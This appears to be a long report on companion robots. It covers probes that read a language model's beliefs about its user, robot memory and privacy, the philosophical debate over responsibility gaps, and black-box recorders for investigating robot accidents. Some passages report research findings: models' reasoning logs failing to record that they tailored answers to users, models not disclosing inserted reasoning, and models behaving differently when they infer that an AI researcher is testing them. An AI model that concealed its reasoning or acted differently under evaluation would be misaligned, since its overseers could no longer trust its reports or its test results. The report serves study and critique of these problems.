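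Another problem is that probes trained on invented users may perform much worse on natural conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on prompts that stated or strongly hinted at who the user was. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but about 0.4 on the model's inferences from natural conversations. A dashboard built this way might work well in a demonstration but badly in Marta's kitchen.

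Their own method learns from about 27,000 real conversations and about 31,000 prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It uses two copies of the same model. The first copy reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. The second copy receives only the questions. The method learns to compress the first copy's activity into 128 numbers that, when inserted into the second copy, make it give the same answers. Probes that read these 128 numbers scored between 0.66 and 0.68 on natural conversations.

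The numbers can also be edited. In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, edits changed the targeted answer 78% of the time, compared with 21% for the same kind of edit to the model's raw activity. But answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time. If a robot had a slider for age, moving it might therefore also change the model's answers about the owner's income. The 128 numbers reproduce only the model's answers about 13 attributes chosen in advance, which may leave out what matters most to a particular person.

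Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, linked internal activity more directly to what a model does. They gave five models pairs of conversations that differed only in hints about the user, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or playground games, and asked for five films. Hints that the user was Black or a child shifted the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was white shifted none. The more a hint changed the activity in certain layers, the more the films tended to change, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing that part of the activity often reduced the effect more than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased the stereotyping. But whether the researchers could remove one trait's influence without affecting the others depended heavily on the model and the trait.

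Newer tools describe a model's activity in words. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a decoder trained to read a model's beliefs about its user from the model's activity, which did better than asking the model directly. A 2026 method on the Transformer Circuits Thread trains one copy of a model to describe activity and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions mention traits such as the user's gender. They become more informative with training, although the training does not reward faithfulness.

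All these methods need access to the model's internal activity. Kim's replies came from GPT-4.1-nano and M2HRI's plans from GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models that outside developers use over the internet. The people who build such a robot can read its memory, but only the language model's owner could attach a probe to the model.

### Whether the robot can explain itself

The evidence suggests that asking a robot to explain a suggestion is a poor way to learn what caused it. If Marta asks, "Why did you suggest soup?", her robot will give a fluent answer, perhaps that it remembered her shoulder, but that answer is just more text from the same model.

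*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they did. The descriptions mostly reflected general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. The largest models were not detectably better than small ones at predicting their own behaviour, and their predictions fitted the small models' behaviour about as well as their own. A robot that says "I tend to respect people's independence" may only be describing how assistants usually behave.

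Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and makers can log it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested how far such logs can be trusted. They gave 15 open models information about a user's leanings, for example political ones, and asked questions on which the models took no firm side without that information. When an answer followed the user's leaning, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

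All 15 models recorded this less often when the information came from a tool, such as a search of the user's files, than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the leaning from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

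This is a problem for companion robots, because many memory systems work like such a tool. The log is likely to be least complete when a robot uses old conversations to guess what its owner would like to hear. Kim's software puts memories into the model's standing instructions, a method that Gema and colleagues did not test.

A user also cannot count on the robot to report what the log contains. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), models followed reasoning that researchers had inserted and did not disclose it to the user.

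A robot's explanation is still useful for deciding what to test. If the robot says it proposed soup because of the user's shoulder, someone can delete that memory and ask again. Comparing the two answers gives evidence about whether the memory affected the proposal, whether or not the result agrees with the explanation.

### What it means for a product to learn

Companies are now bringing such robots into homes. UBTech, a Chinese maker of humanoids, is developing companion robots, and the American company Familiar Machines & Magic is developing one called the Familiar. ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot, has been in the homes of older people in New York State since 2022, and the state's Office for the Aging has reported large falls in loneliness among ElliQ's users. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the robot has learned anything about them, since a talkative machine with no memory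 might also reduce loneliness.

A maker who says that a robot learns about its owner may mean one of several things. The robot may add sentences to a memory, as Kim's software can. It may adjust numbers that represent the owner's tastes, as StARS does. Or the company may use customers' conversations to train its next model, which changes the robot for everyone. In Kim's software and M2HRI, only the memory changes, and the conversation does not alter the language model. *Not Forgotten* describes its system in full, but even there the robot tested had learned its users' preferences from a form. A buyer can learn much less about a robot from an advertisement that promises it will "get to know you".

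Researchers who study care robots are more open about the limits of their work. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews robots that use language models and similar systems to help patients and older people. Most of these robots use the model only for conversation and leave movement to older software. Users generally like them, and several studies found that people stayed engaged for some weeks, but there is little evidence so far of lasting health benefits.

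Reliability is a recurring problem. When older adults in Sweden talked to a robot that ran on GPT-3.5, it interrupted them, replied slowly, repeated itself and gave outdated information. In another study, people with dementia spoke readily to a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a robot, but the robot was harder for them because they had to remember the name that activated it.

### When the model changes overnight

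A company can replace the language model in its robots remotely. Qiu and colleagues describe a robot in a geriatric day-care unit that its developers improved in stages and gave a new language model. Its usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100, it understood people more often, and more conversations succeeded. Patients were better off with the new version, so a rule against updates would be a mistake.

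An update can also change what a robot does with memories that have stayed the same. Marta's robot might suggest soup in 14 of 20 trials before an update, but in only four afterwards, offering to cook in the rest. Her robot's memory would not explain the difference, because neither it nor Marta has changed. A change to the embedding model could have a similar effect one step earlier, by altering which memories are most similar to a question. The makers of Robovie and Tega couldn't predict their robots' behaviour because they couldn't foresee how a person would react. Makers of companion robots that use a language model may also be unable to foresee what their supplier will do.

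Makers can limit this by staying with a fixed version of the model and repeating a large set of test conversations before switching to a new one. However, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that some leading models behave differently when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher. For example, they can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. If a robot's model responds in a similar way to its testers, the tests will not show exactly how it behaves with customers. Makers can also keep a fixed version only as long as the supplier keeps it running. Product law determines who is liable when an update causes harm.

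A remote service can also shut down. In December 2024, Embodied, the maker of the children's robot Moxie, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working without its servers.

### Privacy and attachment

A robot in a kitchen hears visitors as well as its owner, and its memory may hold things that they never agreed to share. Even someone who can't open the memory may learn what is in it. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's choices can reveal what it has stored. If a user asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the agent leaves out places that serve a lot of meat, its user model may list the user as vegetarian. A carer who heard Marta's robot suggest soup every evening could make a similar guess about her health.

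The older people who tried MeBo liked being able to see and delete its memories, but they still had questions about who else could access the memories and what would happen to them after the user died or the service ended. Deleting a memory doesn't remove any copies that the maker or the model's supplier may hold, and the model could draw the same conclusion again from the next conversation.

There is less evidence about emotional dependence. Kim seemed warmer and more trustworthy after six short replies that used facts from a questionnaire, which suggests that a robot can gain some trust with little personalization. MeBo's users were in a better mood and felt more connected to others after a single session than before it, but there was no comparison group, and the effects of one session may not predict those of living with such a companion for a year. A robot that remembers people's stories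 may comfort some of them and give them a reason to call a friend, but for others it may take the friend's place. Studies in which people watch videos can't show which of these happens. Researchers would have to follow owners for months and record how often they see other people, as well as how much they like the robot.

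## A robot pet injures a child: the dispute over the responsibility gap

When a companion robot hurts someone, the cause may lie with its maker, its owner, the supplier of its language model or something the robot learned. Philosophers were arguing about who should be held responsible for such harm long before robots ran on language models. Much of their debate has concerned autonomous weapons, but one of its earliest examples is a robot dog in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004).

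Sony's AIBO could already learn words and new ways of walking, such as when its built-in gait did not suit a deep carpet. Matthias imagined an advanced version that keeps adjusting its gait at home to improve its overall performance. By experimenting, it finds that its battery lasts longer when it gallops, because galloping reduces friction with the floor. Then it runs into a small child and injures him.

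Nobody at Sony programmed the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible.

With an ordinary machine, responsibility depends on the operating manual, written or unwritten. By specifying what the machine will do, the maker hands control of it to the user. If someone burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is, because candles are not supposed to explode. Matthias accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible. For example, if a Mars rover falls into a hole while a technician on Earth is steering it through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the loss.

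The robot dog fits neither half of the candle example. It had no ordinary defect, because it was adjusting its gait as its makers intended. But its makers could not have warned the parents in any manual that it would start to gallop.

### The argument in steps

Matthias's reasoning comes down to this:

1. A person is responsible for harm only if they had control over what caused it.
2. Nobody has control over a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict.
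3. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do.
4. Therefore its makers and users are not responsible for the harm it causes.

On the usual view, the robot isn't responsible either, since it can't answer for what it did. That leaves nobody responsible, and this is the responsibility gap. Matthias thinks society must either give up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new moral and legal way to deal with the gap.

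The conclusion follows from the three premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. The argument depends largely on what "control" means. Matthias holds that people have control when they know the particular facts surrounding their action, can decide freely, and can choose among suitable alternatives based on those facts.

### Why a learning robot makes mistakes

Engineers traditionally treat an error in a machine as a mistake by whoever designed or programmed it. Matthias argues that reinforcement learning is different, because errors are part of how the method works. The robot learns by trying actions in the place where people use it, and it can't find out that an action is bad without sometimes taking it.

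One of his examples is a bank of 16 lifts in a 90-floor tower. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the control system should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there. When the conference ends, this becomes a mistake that the system has to unlearn by trial and error. Even if someone proves mathematically that the lifts will eventually reach the best possible performance, they will keep some people waiting before then. The designer can't remove these errors without removing the learning. The corridor robot that greets Anna also learns by trial and error, using the greeting it currently rates lower one day in twenty.

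Matthias is right about the method, but that doesn't mean a learning robot has to risk hurting people. Designers can limit which actions it tries. The corridor robot will never try pushing Anna, because pushing is not one of its actions.

Also, the gallop was a success when judged by the robot's reward, not an error of this kind, since the robot explored and found what that reward favoured. The trouble was that people chose a reward that took account of the battery but not the child. Matthias could reply that no designer can list everything a reward should include, but collisions with people should be among the first things anyone lists for a machine that runs around homes.

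### Can the makers predict what it will do?

Matthias describes programmers losing control in stages. An expert system reasons from written rules, each of which they can inspect and correct. They can't read a neural network this way, but they can test it after training. With reinforcement learning, training never finishes, so test results go out of date. The maker also can't see what a robot does in someone's home, so it may not hear about a fault until much later.

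Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, agree that makers often can't predict exactly what a learning robot will do. They draw on learning theory, particularly PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which describes when a learner that sees a reasonable number of random examples will probably end up with an approximately correct rule.

Suppose a robot dog has to learn when it is safe to run, from situations that people have labelled "safe" or "unsafe". It has N candidate rules, one of which is perfectly correct, and it picks any rule that fits all its examples. A standard result gives a number of examples that is certainly enough:

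m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

ε is the largest share of situations in which the makers will tolerate a wrong answer, and δ is the largest chance they will accept that the learned rule is wrong more often than that. With 1,000 candidate rules, an ε of 1% and a δ of 5%, the formula gives (6.9 + 3.0) / 0.01, or about 990 examples.

That guarantee doesn't limit how much harm the dog's mistakes do. If the dog makes 500 decisions a day, a 1% error rate still allows an average of five wrong ones, and all five could involve a toddler on the floor. Marino and Tamburrini stress that rare departures from the right behaviour may be disastrous.

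The guarantee also assumes that situations in the home come from the same distribution as the examples. If the makers collected their examples in flats without children, the guarantee doesn't cover a family with a child. It also requires correct labels and a list of candidate rules that includes the right one or something very close to it. A maker usually can't check this last condition, because nobody has a precise definition of "safe to run" to compare the candidates with.

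Marino and Tamburrini add that some simple-looking rules are not PAC-learnable at all, such as those of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)". An example is "run if the hall is empty and the door is shut, or if the child is out and the lights are on". But the result they cite applies only to a learner that must state its answer in that same form, and it depends on a widely held but unproved assumption about what computers can do quickly. A learner allowed to write the rule another way can learn it efficiently.

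In practice, engineers rely less on such theorems than on testing the robot with examples it hasn't seen. But the robot may still overfit, which means it fits the peculiarities of its training examples at the expense of the general pattern. Marino and Tamburrini quote a study of one method in which overfitting made learned rules 10% to 25% less accurate on most problems. Tests may not reveal overfitting if the test examples are unrepresentative in the same way as the training examples. For example, the reward network in Tien and colleagues' feeding robot passed its test but then rewarded moving the spoon behind the person's head.

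All this theory is about learning from labelled examples. Matthias's dog has less to go on, because nobody tells it which gait is right.

So the third premise is true if it means that makers can't predict exactly how a learning robot will behave over months in someone's home. It is much weaker for a maker who lets the dog learn in a laboratory, stops the learning, tests the result and only then sells it. Matthias answers that useful machines have to learn where they work, because their surroundings keep changing, and that people can't do without such machines. His examples of indispensable tasks are planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis, but it is hard to count a toy dog's gait as indispensable.

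### Foreseeing a kind of harm

The second premise is the weakest of the three because a maker can foresee what kind of harm a robot might cause without being able to predict what it will do.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, gives the example of an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle that she can't control or precisely predict once she has sent it off. She makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. Königs says we would hold her responsible because she should have done more to foresee and limit the harm beforehand. Not knowing what the vehicle would do doesn't excuse her, and may even have been a reason for more caution.

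Similarly, the robot dog's makers couldn't have predicted the gallop, but if they rewarded long battery life and let the dog change its gait, they could have foreseen that it might find a faster way to move. They also had evidence from real robots, since some of the gaits that Kohl and Stone's AIBO dogs tried were violent enough to break the robots.

Makers who foresee that a robot dog might move too fast can cap its speed in a part of the software that the learning can't alter. The cap applies to any gait the dog discovers, so the makers don't need to predict the gait. The energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed, so halving the top speed cuts the maximum energy by three-quarters. Engineers often limit harm without predicting its exact cause, as when they design a fuse without knowing which appliance will fail.

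Matthias anticipates part of this objection in a footnote. He grants that makers can predict learning machines statistically, for example that 97% of lifts will run within 1% of their best performance. But he says such a figure is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't answer the question of responsibility. This standard is too strict, because a company that makes car brakes can't guarantee that every one will work either. It can know the failure rate, and people blame it if it ignored a rate that was too high.

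A better reply for Matthias would be that whether an accident is a foreseeable "kind of harm" depends on how it is described. Nobody can foresee an accident in full detail, but any accident is foreseeable if it is described only as "someone gets hurt". If critics may choose the description afterwards, makers will count as responsible for every accident.

Suppose the makers have capped the dog's speed, and it learns from laughter, as Reeti did. A child giggles whenever the dog creeps out from behind the sofa, so it does this more often. One evening it creeps out in front of the child's grandmother, who is startled, falls and breaks her wrist. Should the makers have foreseen this?

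A reasonable test is whether the kind of harm is specific enough to suggest a precaution. "The dog may move too fast" suggests a speed cap. "The dog may startle people" suggests a sound before it comes out of hiding, and designers who reward laughter ought to know that surprises make children laugh. "The dog may cause an injury somehow" suggests no precaution except not selling it. By this test, the makers are probably at fault for the grandmother's fall, though less clearly than for the gallop. In other cases, even careful makers could not have thought of a relevant precaution. Matthias's argument still holds there, but those cases are a small part of what he claimed it covered.

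Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, also question the emphasis on knowledge and control. They cite evidence from cognitive science that people have similar difficulty knowing and controlling their own actions. If responsibility required perfect foresight, people would seldom be responsible for their own behaviour, let alone a robot's.

### Responsibility without control

Marino and Tamburrini mainly object to the first premise. They accept that blame usually requires control, but argue that some kinds of responsibility don't. For example, parents sometimes have to pay compensation for harm their children cause, as do owners for their pets and employers for their workers.

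These comparisons suit learning robots fairly well, because children, pets and workers also learn and act unpredictably. But the example of parents supports the idea of responsibility without control less than it seems to. Marino and Tamburrini describe parents who failed to provide adequate education, care or supervision, which suggests that the parents, like Königs's careless engineer, had some control and used it badly.

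The argument from profit is stronger. Marino and Tamburrini cite an old legal principle, *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, which roughly means that whoever enjoys the benefits should bear the burdens. It is reasonable for a company that earns money from robot dogs to pay for the injuries they cause, even those it could not have prevented. Under this approach, society decides which risks to accept and who will compensate victims, without first tracing every step that led to the accident.

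Matthias already accepts that society can use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. He can reply that making the company pay might be another way to do this, and that it wouldn't show the company did wrong, just as paying under an insurance scheme isn't an admission of fault. Marino and Tamburrini seem to concede the point when they say that the alleged gap concerns moral responsibility only.

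The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Matthias says he will mostly not distinguish between moral and legal responsibility, which makes the gap look wider than it is. If we separate them, the injured child can get compensation even if nobody deserves blame. Whether anyone deserves blame depends on what the makers could have foreseen.

In another footnote, Matthias allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers. He calls this a different point, and adds that there might have been no safer system to sell. But he seems not to notice how much he has conceded. The point matters a great deal to the injured child's family, because people chose to sell a dog that rewrites its own gait when they had safer dogs to offer.

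### Is there a gap, and does it matter?

Some philosophers think the debate started from a confusion. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard rejects the idea that technology creates a responsibility gap, and describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of technology. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises the argument in two cases. If someone can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If nobody can, and machines are not fit to blame, then there is no suitable target for blame, so it is a mistake to demand one and there is still no gap.

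The second half of this is true in some cases. Nobody is to blame when lightning strikes a house, and no one calls that a gap. But a company designed the robot dog, sold it and made money from it. When the dog injures a child, the parents' demand for an answer is at least initially reasonable, and the makers should have to show that they took care. Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines. This seems to add little for the parents of an injured child, since a robot dog can neither apologise sincerely nor pay a hospital bill.

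Königs defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a system's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible for what it did. He doesn't deny that gaps can occur, but finds it unclear when they do. He argues that a system's autonomy can't excuse people's carelessness, recklessness or malice, so a gap can arise only when everyone took proper care. He challenges those who believe in gaps to describe such a case. The closest case among robot pets is one that causes a kind of harm no careful maker could have thought of a precaution against.

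Königs adds that such gaps, if they exist, need not worry anyone much. Makers would have as much reason as before to be careful, despite the usual fear that a gap will make them careless, because careless makers could still be justly blamed, sued or punished.

This is convincing in principle, but it assumes that people can tell careful makers from careless ones. Makers of opaque robots can always say that nobody could have foreseen what the robot learned. If outsiders can't check that claim, some careless makers will escape blame they deserve. The gap would then be in the evidence rather than in moral responsibility, but it would still weaken makers' incentive to be careful.

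Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that Königs contradicts himself by accepting that a responsibility gap exists while denying that it is a problem. Champagne argues that a responsibility gap has to matter to count as one, just as a calamity has to bother somebody, so anyone who admits that the gap exists has admitted that it is a problem. If Matthias had called it "the responsibility problem", nobody could have accepted that it existed and denied that it was a problem.

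Königs anticipated this move. He writes that if a gap is by definition a problem, his claim would be that there are no gaps. Champagne would count that as progress, but only the wording would change. The two would still disagree about whether anything bad happens when a careful maker's robot hurts someone and nobody is to blame.

Champagne's other objection is stronger. Königs wants engineers to foresee and limit the harm, but Champagne says that nobody can do this for a truly autonomous agent, by definition, just as parents can't do it for their adult children. In Champagne's view, only autonomy in this strict sense, something like free will, creates responsibility gaps. Once such a robot is released, no causal link connects its makers to what it does, so it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it.

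Champagne accepts that a robot is not truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input into the particular deed. No robot in this report comes close to true autonomy by that standard, and Matthias's own example doesn't create a responsibility gap. The robot dog galloped to extend its battery life because its makers rewarded that, and they could have changed its behavior by changing the reward or capping its speed. Champagne also says that nobody has yet built robots that make their own decisions, which puts the problem in the future.

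Champagne's practical advice to settle responsibility beforehand is still useful for present robots. Champagne proposes either not releasing such machines or requiring the people who release them to accept publicly that they will answer for the results. A toy company that promised this would have a strong reason to consider the risks of galloping before a child got hurt.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They say that some harm is blameless, and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. For them, the important question is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. This is a better question to ask the makers of a robot dog, because they can work on it before anyone is hurt.

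### Several gaps instead of one

The dispute so far has been about blame, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that people expect more of each other than to accept blame, and that AI can undermine each expectation separately. This table applies their four gaps to the robot dog.

| Gap | What may be missing | Example with the robot dog |
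|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Everyone involved has a good excuse for not foreseeing the gallop |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | The engineers can't tell the parents why the dog ran where it did |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | A safety agency relied on the company's experts and can't say why it allowed the dog |
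| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm, and act on it | The engineers thought only about battery life |

The division shows why compensation alone may not satisfy the family. Money partly makes up for the injury, but the family still has no explanation of what happened, and another robot dog could still gallop. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a rich company may find it easier to pay than to change. They also doubt that making the software explainable would be enough. Experts may be able to explain an accident months later even if nobody could have prevented it.

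Opacity does not always excuse people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on public roads while knowing that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure about blaming the developers, who have less power over such decisions. In the robot dog's case, whoever approved its sale might therefore be most open to blame, even if they never saw the code.

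They also point out that gaps can arise without any learning. In a large organisation, many people may each contribute a little to a bad result, and none of them may have done enough wrong to deserve much blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The work on a companion robot may also be split between companies, with one building the body, another the memory software and a third the language model. If the supplier changes the language model and the robot gives dangerous advice the next day, each company can blame the others. The problem of many hands may be a bigger source of gaps today than the trial-and-error learning that worried Matthias.

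Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour designing systems for "meaningful human control". This requires, among other things, that for each relevant action of the system, at least one person knows what the system can and can't do and understands that others may rightly hold them to account. A robot company could apply this by naming that person before a sale and treating the robot as not ready if nobody fits the description.

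### Sharing responsibility with users and robots

Users are also among the many hands, especially when they teach the robot. Matthias observes that the surroundings gain influence as the programmer loses it. If the dog had learned from being stroked, and the child's parents had stroked it every time it ran, they would have helped to cause the gallop.

*Mind the gap* (Gunkel, 2017) discusses a real case of a system that learned from its users. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on social media, and within a day it was posting racist messages. A company spokesperson first blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Two days after the launch, a vice president apologised, but in Gunkel's reading, Microsoft took responsibility only for failing to anticipate the abuse, not for the messages themselves.

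If the test is whether a kind of harm suggests a precaution, Microsoft was seriously at fault for not anticipating that users would teach its chatbot insults. Anyone who lets strangers on the internet teach a chatbot can foresee that some of them will do this, and can filter what it posts. The users who taught it insults on purpose were also to blame, but that doesn't reduce Microsoft's responsibility, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity.

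Unlike those users, parents at home mean no harm and may not know what the robot is learning. The teacher who supervised Senft and colleagues' robot was somewhere in between. She could veto its proposals, but they sometimes came faster than she could consider them. It would be unfair to blame her for missing a bad one if the designers had given her too little time, because someone with a veto is responsible only if they have a real chance to use it.

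Gunkel thinks social robots complicate matters further, because people don't treat them as mere tools. An advertisement for Jibo, a talking home robot, placed it somewhere between a family's possessions and the family itself. Soldiers have given their bomb-disposal robots names and promotions, and mourned them when they were destroyed. Gunkel weighs three ways to respond.

One response to the gap is to insist that robots are tools and that people are responsible for everything the robots do. This keeps responsibility clear, but Gunkel worries that it might discourage companies from developing learning robots, and that it ignores how robots like Jibo encourage people to become attached to them. Another response is to give robots some responsibility of their own, as the law does with corporations. A robot that followed moral rules without caring about anyone might behave well most of the time,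 but critics have compared it to a psychopath.

The third response, hybrid responsibility, spreads responsibility over a network of people, organisations and machines. It suits the facts, since the gallop had causes in the reward, the learning rule, the flat and the family. But Gunkel objects that somebody still has to decide how much responsibility belongs to each part of the network, and the people and organisations in it all have a motive to pass their share on. At the Nuremberg trials, subordinates said they had only followed orders. After the abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, senior officials blamed a few bad soldiers. After the financial crisis of 2008, responsibility was spread so widely that nobody seemed to have any.

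Gunkel describes the drawbacks of all three without choosing between them. For the robots in this report, the first seems best, provided that "people" includes managers, suppliers and regulators as well as engineers. Gunkel's worry about discouraging innovation is reasonable, but he also notes that it may be good for companies to think twice, as drug makers have to. Someone can be fond of a robot dog and still expect its maker to answer for what it does.

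### Whom people blame

Ordinary people don't always follow this advice. In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 40 undergraduates spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid from the same series as Robovie II. At the end, Robovie wrongly told each student that they had not done well enough in a game to win $20. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held it morally accountable to some degree. On average, they considered it less accountable than a human who did the same, but more so than a vending machine.

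Most of the students gave Robovie some of the blame, although a hidden operator was controlling the robot and its mistake was part of the experiment. A company whose robot seems lively and independent might benefit from the same reaction, whether or not it intends to.

Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, found that when a robot was more autonomous, people gave it more credit and blame, and themselves and other participants less. If this carries over to homes, parents may feel less responsible for a robot dog the more independent it seems, even if they trained it.

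Evidence from cars suggests that outsiders may lean the other way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described fatal accidents in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one made an error, people blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the machine less than the human. People who hear about a robot dog's accident might likewise focus on the parents who encouraged it to run and overlook the company that set no speed limit.

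That is only a guess, because none of these three experiments involved a robot that had learned from its user. Researchers could test it by describing the same injury to several groups of people. In one version the dog would have learned to gallop in the factory, in another by itself at home, and in a third because the family praised it for running. Each person would rate how much blame the maker, the family and the dog deserved. The researchers should also vary whether the maker could easily have capped the dog's speed, to see whether people notice the missing precaution.

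## Recording and investigating a social robot accident

Investigators have to find out why the dog galloped before anyone can fairly blame the maker, the family or the dog. When an aircraft crashes, they can consult its flight data recorder. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots should carry a similar device to continuously record sensor readings and relevant internal data. Here "black box" means a recorder that investigators can open, whereas people often call a neural network a black box because they can't see how it works. Winfield and Jirotka call the recorder "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to put social robots among people without one.

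### What the recorder stores

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard, free for anyone to use, for the recorder. The log is a plain text file made up of records. One record describes the robot and names the person responsible for it, another gives the number and dates of the stored records, and the rest cover what the robot senses and does. Each record has a date, a time and a checksum, a short code for detecting corrupted text.

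| What the recorder stores | Example | Default interval |
|---|---|---|
| Motor positions and short-range sensor readings | Angle of the left wheel | 2 seconds |
| Camera images | One still picture | 10 seconds |
| Commands and replies | "Halt" | Whenever they occur |
| Decisions, with a reason if there is one | Turn left: "obstacle detected" | None given |

When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. Aircraft recorders also do this and typically keep the last 17 to 25 hours, while a car's recorder may keep only 30 seconds, according to Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*.

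A robot dog running at two metres per second covers four metres in the two seconds between motor records, so it could hit a child and stop without the log showing the collision. The recording intervals are only defaults, so makers can record more often.

*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) makes nearly every sensor, motor and decision field optional, presumably because robots differ so much. A log with little more than times and checksums would therefore comply. Winfield calls the draft incomplete and invites comments.

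### Rose's fall

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues propose that investigators combine the robot's log with witness statements to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it happening again. They recommend why-because analysis, in which investigators link each event to its causes and check each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one.

In a fictional example, Rose, an older woman with a care robot, climbs on a chair to reach a high cupboard, slips and lies on the kitchen floor until a neighbour finds her. The robot should have called for help. A paramedic says it was wandering about aimlessly, and a cleaner says she regularly wiped it with disinfectant. The log for the previous 24 hours shows faulty sensor data and repeated losses of connection to the hub that links the devices in Rose's home, including around the time of her fall. The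 robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem.

The investigators conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. The disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's sensors, and every way of raising the alarm depended on the hub, including the bracelet that Rose had forgotten to wear. Their first recommendation is a backup connection over the mobile phone network.

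The log helps to clear the robot of one suspicion and confirm another, but the researchers wrote all the evidence themselves. A proper test needed investigators who didn't know the answer. In a 2022 pilot, five volunteers acted out Rose's accident with a Pepper robot. All five were men, so Rose was renamed Ross. Winfield reports that the two investigators correctly worked out the robot's role from the log and some unreliable testimony, but he withheld the details because the team planned to stage the accident again.

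### The warehouse accident

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives a much fuller account of a later test, in which volunteers acted out two injuries in a mock warehouse. The test used an upper-body exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears. An exoskeleton is not a social robot in the usual sense, but it let the researchers try out the same kind of recorder and investigation.

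In the story, Paul wears the exoskeleton to lift boxes onto high shelves while Mike supervises. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's extra strength to push him on purpose, but Paul denies pushing him and says Mike was goading him. Mike goes home, and Paul carries on alone against his manager's advice. A box then falls on Paul's face and knocks him out. He later says the exoskeleton stopped him from raising his hands to protect himself. The manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement. The paramedic couldn't move Paul's arm because the exoskeleton was stiff.

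The recorder was meant to store 12 values every second. Six came from sensors that detect muscle activity and from the resulting decisions to move the elbows, and six gave the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. Because of a minor fault on the day, it captured no data from the muscle sensors.

| Question | What the log showed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | No movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle | Perhaps not (low confidence) |
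| Why did the box fall on Paul? | Every value dropped to zero | The exoskeleton lost power (high confidence) |

The second finding was right, because the researchers had planned the power cut. They call the zeros unambiguous evidence of the cut, but also report that a log full of zeros could mean the recorder had failed. They therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working. In this case, Paul's account and the stiff arm also pointed to a power cut.

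The low confidence in the first finding is also justified because a shove can last less than a second. The investigators couldn't say whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped.

They recommended that co-workers keep a safe distance and that an instruction to stop work be compulsory. They also recommended that the exoskeleton not freeze under a load when it loses power, and that it warn the wearer if its muscle sensors fail.

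Afterwards, the investigators said they would have asked better questions if they had read the log before the interviews. They also warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. They found the data hard to interpret. One of the two was an authority on accident investigation in aviation and health care, but their team had no exoskeleton expert.

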